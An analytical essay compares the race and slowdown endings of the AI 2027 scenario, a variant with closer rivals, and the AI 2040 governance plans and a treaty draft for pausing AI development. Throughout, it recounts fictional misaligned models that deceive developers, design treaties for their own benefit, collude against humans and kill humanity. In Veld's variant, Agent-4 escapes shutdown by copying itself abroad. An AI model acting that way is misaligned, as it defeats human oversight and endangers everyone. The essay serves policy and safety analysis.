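# Decisions to slow, pause or race as branch points in AI scenarios

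## The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of AI development from 2025 to 2030. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models take over more and more of its AI research, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company trying to catch up. The story divides at a branch point in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using OpenBrain's best model. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using it, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down, and by 2030 people are starting to settle the solar system.

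AI 2027 makes two very different endings depend on a single vote, but much of the difference between them comes from factors other than the speed of AI development.

AI 2027 measures speed with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain does ten months' worth of research in a month. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate account for about half of current AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate in this part of the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times faster. The multiplier is relative to the speed of human researchers, so if they would have hit hard limits after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 hits the same limits after about five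 weeks.

### The vote

In August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. OpenBrain's lead is two months, the time DeepCent would need to reach OpenBrain's present level. The lead would be longer if China had not stolen an earlier OpenBrain model that February. In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, the first model that is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's multiplier rises to 50.

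The company's safety team then starts to suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. One clue is that adding random noise to the model unexpectedly improves its results on some alignment tasks. Another is that probes of its internal activity keep flagging themes of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, though such probes also raise false alarms. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use the older model to design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leadership is interested but does nothing, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

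The first decision in the story is private and favors racing. A whistleblower reopens it in October by giving the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in. The White House has its own worries, including that a private company is becoming too powerful. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the CEO but drops the idea when OpenBrain's staff protest.

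The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on a model that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust the model carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government can either cripple the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or get a last-minute treaty. The CEO, pretending to be neutral, suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

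The committee votes only on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 internally. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would change the outcome. The evidence, the lead and the committee are the same in both. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment, but the public is just as angry and the officials are just as nervous in the story that leads up to the race.

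Nobody outside the company and the executive branch has a say in the decision. OpenBrain's American competitors pushed in July for regulation that would slow it down, but they were too late. Foreign governments call for a pause without success. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, adds in its summary that the company and defense officials who decide would lose much of their own power by slowing down. Even in the race ending, four of the ten decision-makers vote for a slowdown, which perhaps overestimates the support it would have.

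### A delay of four months

After the race vote, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. The company starts using Agent-5 internally in November. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that in this ending AI becomes vastly better than the best human at AI research in November 2027 and superintelligent in December. Superintelligent here means much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A chart in the AI Futures Project's summary gives multipliers of 250 and 2,000 for those two milestones.

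After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running under tighter restrictions. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, multiplying its alignment expertise by five, and within weeks they have enough evidence for OpenBrain to shut the model down. OpenBrain then trains a replacement, Safer-1, which must reason in English that people can read. This requirement makes Safer-1 less capable, with an AI R&D progress multiplier that barely reaches 20, compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain as having spent October training a worse model than the one it had in September.

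The recovery is quick. In January 2028 Safer-2 roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October, and in February Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200. In April, Safer-4 is superintelligent.

| Month | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 stays in use (70x) | Safer-1 replaces Agent-4 (20x) |
| November 2027 | AI vastly better than any human at AI research (250x) | OpenBrain absorbs most of its American rivals' computing power |
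| December 2027 | Superintelligence (2,000x) | DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain |
| January 2028 | Superintelligence already in use | Safer-2 regains Agent-4's October level |
| February 2028 | | Safer-3 (200x), with DeepCent-1 at 150x |
| April 2028 | | Safer-4, superintelligence |

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 on the race branch and four months later, in April 2028, on the slowdown branch. The delay is nearly the same at other points. On the slowdown branch, OpenBrain gets back to Agent-4's level three months after giving it up, and it passes a multiplier of 200 about three months later than on the race branch. Almost the whole delay therefore happens at once, in the autumn, and from then on the two branches move at roughly the same speed. Counting from March 2027, when AI in the story first outdoes the best human programmers, reaching superintelligence takes thirteen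 months instead of nine.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's algorithmic research falls from 70 times human speed to 20 for a few weeks. Even this slowest stretch is close to its speed in August, at the height of what the characters call an intelligence explosion.

Such a short delay can achieve so much because AI systems also do most of the alignment research in those months. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without them, so a delay of the same length spent on human research alone would have achieved very little. The speed of AI research makes the situation dangerous, but it also allows alignment problems to be fixed quickly, provided that people can trust the models doing the work. Safer-1's readable reasoning is meant to make that trust possible.

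AI 2027 also says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than it describes, so a year of the story might take ten weeks or five years. A four-month delay is small compared with that range, so within the scenario the committee has less influence over when superintelligence arrives than the unknown difficulty of building it does.

### What changes besides speed

The endings differ in at least three ways besides their dates, and each affects the outcome, so comparing them does not isolate the value of slowing down.

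The slowdown ending depends partly on computing power. By November OpenBrain's lead is disappearing, and the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for DeepCent. The companies' leaders accept this because they get seats in the merged project. Without the merger, the slowdown looks much worse. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level in December, and by then AI does all the research on both sides, so human ingenuity can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. OpenBrain pulls ahead again because it has five times as many chips. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by 25% at first and later by 40%.

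The same August contingency plan for seizing rivals' data centers exists in both endings. The racing OpenBrain simply never needs it.

Alignment also succeeds in the slowdown ending, because the enlarged team finds a new training method. Slowing down is not enough by itself, since Safer-1 comes out of much the same training as Agent-4 and is misaligned too. The team, which has grown by hundreds by December, finds the method by training a series of bad models, reading their reasoning to see what went wrong, and trying again. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Even within the story, opinions are mixed on whether Safer-4 is really aligned when it arrives, and AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the staff beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close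 behind.

The slowdown ending leaves a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President, in control of a superintelligence that follows orders. Some of them daydream about taking over the world. They let the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly, but AI 2027 calls it an open question whether such a committee would ever give up its control, and sketches how it might go either way. The merger that saves OpenBrain's lead therefore also creates a new danger, and the story relies on the committee members behaving fairly well. The race ending has no equivalent danger, because the AI takes over from everyone.

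In AI 2027, the slowdown gives people a chance to fix the problem, but their success depends mostly on other things that the scenario adds separately. The delay was necessary because nobody in the story would have discarded the best model and rebuilt it in a more readable form while insisting on full speed, and without that rebuilding the alignment team would have had nothing it could read. But without the computing power, the outside researchers, the luck with training or the committee's restraint, the same four months would have ended badly.

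### The pause that neither ending contains

In neither ending do governments agree to stop before superintelligence exists, though they get several chances.

China first approaches the United States about arms control in August 2027, before the story splits, because it expects to lose the race. American diplomats show no interest. In the race ending, the Chinese leader tries again in November, when DeepCent is three months behind and his experts have frightened him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the President agrees with them. The two sides reach a treaty in 2029, but their misaligned AIs have designed it for their own benefit.

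Despite its name, the slowdown ending also has the United States racing China. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project, and an inspectorate modeled on the one for nuclear energy. Engineers on both sides think they could verify a deal, but neither government is convinced or wants to look as if it is giving in, so they do not reach one. In February 2028 Safer-3 sets out the President's options, including a compromise with China that would leave more breathing room. The President chooses to race instead, under the slogan "We win, they lose." A treaty follows in July, three months after superintelligence arrives.

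That February decision is effectively a branch point too, although AI 2027 follows only one outcome. The OpenBrain committee's slowdown is unilateral and lasts one autumn. After that, the United States races for the rest of the scenario, with a better-aligned model and far more chips. The happier ending therefore doesn't show what international restraint could achieve, because there is none until the AIs negotiate it.

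### How the authors wrote the endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, discarding drafts and starting over, without aiming for a particular ending. This process produced the race ending. They then returned to the committee's vote and wrote a second branch, this time asking which continuation would be most likely to leave humans in control.

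AI 2027 offers its race ending as a guess about what follows from racing, and its slowdown ending as a guess about what a good outcome would look like if one happened, with events chosen with that outcome already in view. Comparing the two is a bit like comparing the average smoker with a non-smoker picked for having lived to ninety. The comparison may well point in the right direction, but the size of the difference is meaningless. Judging the vote itself would require the most plausible sequel to a vote to slow down, which could easily include a failed alignment effort, a Chinese lead or a war.

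*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending, as the title of one appendix states. That appendix endorses the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but not many of the other choices in either branch. A second appendix describes the ending as a best guess at how humanity could muddle through, given luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. It says this is not a plan anyone should aim for, but states a suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like it. *AI 2027* promised recommendations later, and these came in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, calls on the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown.

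### Critics of the branch

The blogger Sergey (2025) responded to the scenario in *LessDoom* the day after it came out and objected first to its two endings. In one, people do what the authors think is right and get abundance, while in the other they do what the authors think is wrong and everyone dies. Sergey argued that most readers will skip the caveats, which are in an appendix, and take this contrast as a policy endorsement. Sergey also argued that the endings leave out the main downside of slowing down, that Chinese companies might win, and asked for a third ending in which they do.

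The complaint about presentation seems right, and the way the second ending was chosen strengthens it. The complaint about the downside of slowing is only half right. The slowdown ending does show OpenBrain losing its whole lead by December and China thinking about war, but *AI 2027* then rescues the company with the Defense Production Act and never shows that rescue failing. It is less clear that the missing ending would be a Chinese victory in Sergey's sense. DeepCent's model is misaligned in both existing endings, and in the slowdown ending it betrays China to the American AI. On the scenario's own assumptions, if DeepCent won the race, it would probably lose control of its model just as OpenBrain does in the race ending. A commenter under Sergey's post similarly argued that an unaligned AI kills everyone whichever country built it. A reader who thinks alignment is easy will find Sergey's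 missing ending much more worrying than the one *AI 2027* does contain.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the race ending as the one where everyone dies because the United States cares too much about beating China. But he doubted that losing to a misaligned AI would be so final. The scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's, and Buterin asked what would happen if the defenders had it too. If they could sense and filter out pathogens, for instance, a biological attack would be far from certain to wipe people out. He also worried about the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and have it win, which is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending.

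Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, conceded some of this. He agreed that real events would probably be messier than the story and that the single dominant AI was a bad assumption. He wanted international coordination over AI development, which would be dominant only in the sense that the UN Security Council is. He conceded less about defense. He thought a friendly AI could foil any particular attack, but that by then power would be too concentrated for a friendly rival to exist, as when the American companies merge in his own slowdown ending. A rival six months behind would probably be too late. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that aligning a model would set a company back by more than that.

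By that last estimate, which Kokotajlo made after the scenario, the scenario's slowdown is on the short side. OpenBrain gets back to Agent-4's level in three months, with the help of an enormous amount of trustworthy AI labor. Even a delay that short would put a company with a two-month lead behind its competitors unless the government helped.

Tom Davidson, another researcher in the thread, doubted that a six-month lead would be decisive. He argued that a defender half a year behind would still have time to act, because building robots and factories takes years, and that this was a reason against merging everything into one project. If Davidson is right, the merger in the slowdown ending removes a valuable safeguard, because it leaves nobody in the United States to notice if OpenBrain gets alignment wrong. Lukas Finnveden replied that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned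 one among them, would probably cooperate against humanity and share the gains, so having more of them would not by itself protect people. Both points can be true, since having more companies makes it more likely that at least one model is aligned but doesn't help if they are all misaligned.

Other doubts concern the scenario's speed. One expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like this to happen, and that people were beginning to appreciate how much real-world inertia would delay complete social change. This objection applies more to the robot factories of 2028 than to the research loop inside OpenBrain, which needs little besides computers. It also applies equally to both endings. Slower change would give a slowdown more time to work, but it does not determine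 how the committee should vote.

### Closer rivals and a model that resists

Nine months after AI 2027, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a variant that tests two of the original's assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, and drops the assumption that people can simply turn Agent-4 off. Veld keeps the original timeline to avoid muddying the analysis with too many changes at once, though he makes some smaller ones: alignment is somewhat easier and the government somewhat more competent.

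The close race changes the politics well before October. Companies that need money rush their models to market, and in the early summer of 2027 a NeuroMorph model makes a software change that kills four hospital patients. The public hears about dangerous AI months earlier than in the original. Congress passes a bill that requires companies to hand over their best models for national security testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. The government therefore already has some practice responding to dangerous AI when the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

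It also has a second model for comparison. The President orders each company's model to evaluate the other's, and the Department of Energy oversees the process. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The branch point is the same, but the decision-maker is different, the evidence is better, and the vote to slow down is no longer close.

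This doesn't work, because Agent-4 has already arranged for copies of itself to survive elsewhere. Over the following weeks it gains a foothold in a dozen or more countries. The United States falls behind China for the first time. As in the original, the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge the companies, this time into Elaris, whose model looks trustworthy. Elaris reserves 20% of its computing power for alignment and control. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data center with drones, and other countries threaten worse. By the end of the year the United States, China and the few other countries with enough chips to matter have signed a treaty.

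Veld's story includes a real international pause that begins before any company has built superintelligence, which neither original ending has. At the start of 2028 the signatories switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on. The economy suffers badly. A ban on AI research and development lasts until late in the year, when a "speed limit" replaces it. But the pause has little to do with wisdom, because threats force the United States to accept it. The AIs negotiate the deal, which includes giving the two misaligned ones three quarters of the universe beyond Earth.

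This is a problem for the original branch point. The Oversight Committee's decision matters because Agent-4 stays off once somebody turns it off. If it doesn't stay off, a vote in October 2027 comes too late to settle much, and the decision that mattered was the one in September, or an earlier one about whether to build Agent-4 at all. In comments published with the variant, Kokotajlo admitted that Agent-4 just giving up was a flaw in the slowdown ending, and wrote that a real system at that level would probably find some way to resist. He also found Veld's series of upheavals and the grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he noted that such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He added that perhaps the United States would simply have kept racing and won.

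Veld's conclusions about competition are mixed. He expects companies with close rivals to be more reluctant to slow down and to shift computing power away from safety. He gave this little weight in the story because the original OpenBrain uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment, so it has little to cut. He also thinks that early products make the public more aware, and that having several companies improves the odds that one gets alignment right. He says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project team. Elaris's success depends partly on that optimism, so his happier result is weak evidence that more competition is safer.

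### The scenario against the calendar

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of their scenario with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. To get the 65% figure, they estimated how far reality had moved along each forecast's predicted path and averaged the results by category. Averaging over individual predictions gives a higher figure (a mean of 75% and a median of 84%), but nearly half of those predictions are about computing power, which they consider less informative.

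The figures behind the average vary a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, and the best actual score was 74.5%.

The progress multiplier is the most important forecast for the two endings, because everything after early 2027 depends on it, and the actual multiplier was behind the forecast. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the value at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year. One reason was a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers took longer to do their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate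 of a twofold speedup in coding. That still implies a considerably smaller speedup for AI research as a whole, because experiments have to wait for computing power. One of the graders later wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that this part of the grading was arguably too harsh, because there had been real improvement during 2025 and the starting point had been wrong.

If the 65% pace held, the story's 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The committee would vote in early 2029, around the inauguration of a new president, under the first estimate, and about a year later under the second. Both estimates are based on 2025 alone, and the AI Futures Project has since updated its timelines twice, in April and August 2026. The estimates don't indicate which way a committee would vote, but whoever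 votes will probably have had more warning than the people in the story.

The other correction in the grading makes a slowdown harder. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the actual gap between the top American companies was roughly zero to two months, which is closer to Veld's version than to their own. OpenBrain needs three months to rebuild its model and get back to where it was. A real company that did the same would fall behind at least one American competitor before it finished, and a committee with authority over only that company could do nothing about the others.

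## Scenarios in which governments set the speed

A government can slow down every AI company in its territory at once, so its slowdown doesn't give the lead to a domestic competitor, but companies abroad could still pull ahead. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China deal with this by slowing down together. Thomas Larsen led the project, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so neither has to fear the other cutting corners to get ahead.

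In this story, the two governments' deal delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. By comparison, the committee in *AI 2027* gained four months by slowing down one company.

### How Plan A unfolds

In *AI 2040*, AI companies keep racing for the first two years. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over whether to race China or make a deal with it. *AI 2040* leaves open who wins. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a summary from a Japanese AI consultancy, the data centers under construction in 2028 cost twice the US military budget.

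In 2029 the president proposes a joint regime to China, and China accepts. Its leaders also worry about job losses, social disruption and rogue superintelligence, and they fear what the United States might do if it developed superintelligence first. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It therefore depends on tracking chips. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few factories can make, in data centers that are hard to hide. The big data center owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. The declarations start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip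 used as a common unit of computing power. Within a year they cover every company with more than about 2,800. At first, roughly 1% of sales are untraced. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a slightly different figure, with 98.5% of existing chips found. He wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its six listed authors.

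Plan A begins with a pause. All new training stops during the first year, but people can keep using existing models while inspectors fit the data centers with devices that would reveal any new training. Most other countries join by the end of the year, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

The two countries also move their chips to licensed sites that both can audit. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that there would be two types of data center. One would only serve customers, whose conversations with AI would stay private, and slow connections between its chips would make it very inefficient for training. The other would be for research and training. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure that the companies there log and publish everything they do, except for the finished models. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing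 an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Alexander estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready.

Research starts again in 2030 under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may be. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models. Because everyone can read how the leading models work, dozens of companies in many countries catch up. The United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and the rest of the world shares 45%.

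In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the Consortium prefers progress that comes from more computing power to progress that comes from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data center but cannot recall an algorithm that has leaked. Publishing all research helps slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can immediately use, but it probably doesn't help enough. A commenter on LessWrong quoted co-author Romeo Dean as conceding on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulators.

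If the race resumed, the new computing power would make it faster than it was before the deal, so the new data centers have self-destruct switches that either government can use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, the owners would presumably destroy their chips rather than lose them.

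Between 2030 and 2035, AI advances through the range of human ability. The deal slows the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, more than any other, but the changes would still feel fast to the people living through them. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year. Most Americans lose their jobs and live on a dividend, which the government funds with fees on computing power and robots. These figures come from the authors' own economic model, and critics have found them hard to believe.

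In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the limit on its capabilities. At this level, the authors think, people can still control AI even if they aren't sure it is aligned. The models stay in guarded data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment. Around 2040 the researchers are confident enough to give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. Soon afterward the AIs begin to advance carefully toward superintelligence.

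The date in the title is flexible. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander writes that the AIs move on to superintelligence so soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and that he would give them until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

### Reasons for not going slower

Alexander favors pushing toward expert-level AI in the early 2030s, despite the danger of superintelligence, mainly because the deal will not last forever. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the world spent fifty years doing nothing, it would probably end up back in the race with little to show for it.

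Alexander adds that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could use them to build a dangerous military AI, though the authors calculate that this would take more than a decade. Technology also keeps improving, so a model that needs a city-sized data center today may eventually need only a university's computers, and then no inspector could find everyone capable of training one. Alexander thinks governments could prevent this only by slowing the whole economy or by policing it in ways that would seem authoritarian.

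His last reason, which was left out of the scenario's main text, is that advanced AI could protect people from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. The danger from AI falls as alignment research advances, while the danger from everything else builds up, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. Alexander thinks this point is decades away, not centuries.

Kokotajlo has a separate reason for wanting capable AI before the long pause. He told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people might solve it in a few years. A halt at today's level of AI would give human researchers more time, but much weaker AI to help them.

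Much of this depends on a guess about how long the deal would hold. There is much less reason to hurry to expert-level AI if the deal would last fifty years, but a deal that collapsed after three would end before the pause that the plan relies on. Alexander reports that the authors would recommend a slower or faster schedule if circumstances changed.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction, though one plausible enough to aim for. The scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, but every other country has to behave as the group thinks it really would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. *AI 2040* therefore assumes that the United States makes a serious offer and forecasts that China would accept it in 2029.

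Kokotajlo calls this method scenario scrutiny. He thinks many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody writes out, step by step, what carrying them out would involve. He would also like people to play war games in which someone is assigned to make the plan fail. Before the Battle of Midway, the Japanese navy played a game in which the American fleet lay in wait to the north and wrecked the attackers. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know about the attack, and the navy then lost the battle in much the same way.

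Plan A is better evidence about slowing down than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, whose events were chosen to reach a good outcome. Plan A fixes what one government does and tries to predict the rest. But this still assumes a lot. The United States has to choose well in 2029 and keep choosing well through the elections of 2032 and 2036, and the main story never tests what an ordinary or hostile president would do to the deal. Plan A explains this good judgment by saying that trustworthy AI forecasters and advisers will help voters and politicians see where each policy leads. That might happen, but it comes too late to explain the 2029 decision, on which the rest of the plan depends.

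The authors do not expect governments to follow the plan. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. Kokotajlo later raised his estimate from 15% to 18%. He thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong that largely supports the advice, describes the story as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real future will be harder to understand and relate to.

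### The faster plans

The president in 2029 has other options, and the site sketches four of them. Kokotajlo arranges all five by speed, starting with the fastest.

In Plan D, the race scenario, the president promises light regulation, and the companies automate their own research as fast as they can while devoting at least 1% of their resources to safety. AI research runs 5 times as fast as today in early 2030, when AI takes over coding, and 2,000 times as fast by the end of the year. Superintelligence follows in early 2031. The site calls this path atrocious, and all five authors who gave odds consider it the most likely, at 25% to 50%.

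In Plan C the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows. Kokotajlo puts the present lead over China at about six months, so the delay would be a few months at most. In the story, the president first tries for a deal, but China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centers. The leading company then reluctantly pauses just before its AI can do all of the company's research, and starts again when competitors catch up.

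Plan B also slows China down against its will. A mild version would use very strict export controls, and harsher ones would use cyberattacks or missiles. The US president merges the main American AI companies into one project under presidential control and offers access to frontier AI to countries that join the American side. Each side escalates because it fears that the other will get there first, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and moving closer to war.

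In these sketches, Plan D continues into the race ending of *AI 2027* and Plan C into its slowdown ending. The slowdown ending was the hopeful branch of the earlier story, but the sketches describe Plan C as better than Plan D but still bad.

Lifland, who wrote the site's comparison of the plans, estimated how much time each one would leave between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that could take over the world. He also estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. He gave Plan D about one year and a 25% chance, Plan C 1.1 years and 40%, Plan B two or three years (depending on how violent it is) and 50%, and Plan A six years and 72%. He is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other three, but not at all confident in the exact numbers.

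By these estimates, Plan C gains only about five weeks over Plan D, but its chance of avoiding a takeover is fifteen percentage points higher. Plan A gains almost five years over Plan C, and its chance is another thirty-two points higher. Lifland must therefore think either that a few weeks at the right moment are worth far more than the same weeks at another time, or that a company's safety effort matters a great deal whatever its speed. He may well think both. Either way, the speed of AI development explains only part of the difference between these plans, as it did in *AI 2027*.

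### Stopping for decades

Plan S, for "shut it all down," is the slowest scenario. A new president tells the world that nobody should build god and seeks a global ban, and China agrees. Companies can keep running the models they have, but large training runs stop and research into better algorithms becomes illegal. AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Some secret projects continue, but progress is at least ten times slower than before.

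The authors are sympathetic to a ban and think it might even be better than their own proposal, Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a ban to collapse within a decade or so, after which the world would return to the race having learned little about aligning more capable systems. But they admit a ban is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who know little about AI are less likely to get it wrong.

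A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that governments could prepare for the deal's collapse by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and by scattering the teams that know how to build them. If the deal then failed, rebuilding would take perhaps ten to twenty years, which would leave time to make a new one. The commenter also expected the world to become more peaceful and democratic during a long pause, so waiting would itself help. One author replied that the proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

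*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty for a long halt. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on preventing catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI, published it eight months before Plan A came out. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that could later admit other countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

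The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. This is a strict limit, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. A country that signed could keep using existing models, but it would have to stop training new ones with as much computation as some models already released by 2025.

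This compute cap would not stop progress on its own, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. The treaty also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place outside a monitored facility. Members could sanction countries that did not join and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to build superintelligence.

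The treaty and Plan A find and monitor chips in much the same way, but they take opposite approaches to research. Plan A's governments publish research so that everyone can check it, while Scher and colleagues want people to stop doing the most dangerous research. Publication makes cheating by companies easier to notice, but it also gives the latest methods to anyone with hidden chips.

Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. They accept that it would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet, and suggest approaching it in stages.

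### Political objections to Plan A

Semafor's reviewer thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed, and asked whether a more optimistic message would sell better. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that savvier people might turn it into something more compelling. He similarly told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if people probably won't listen. That is a fair defense of writing the plan down, but it doesn't make adoption more likely. Alexander's more practical defense is that governments make large changes during crises and tend to use a plan that already exists, so someone should have a good one ready.

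A reader of the group's announcement asked why the government never takes over the AI companies. In the story these companies are powerful and unpopular, candidates compete to sound dramatic, and the Defense Production Act gives the government a legal way to do it. The government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed in superintelligence, and the reader doubted that a government with that belief would leave the technology in private hands.

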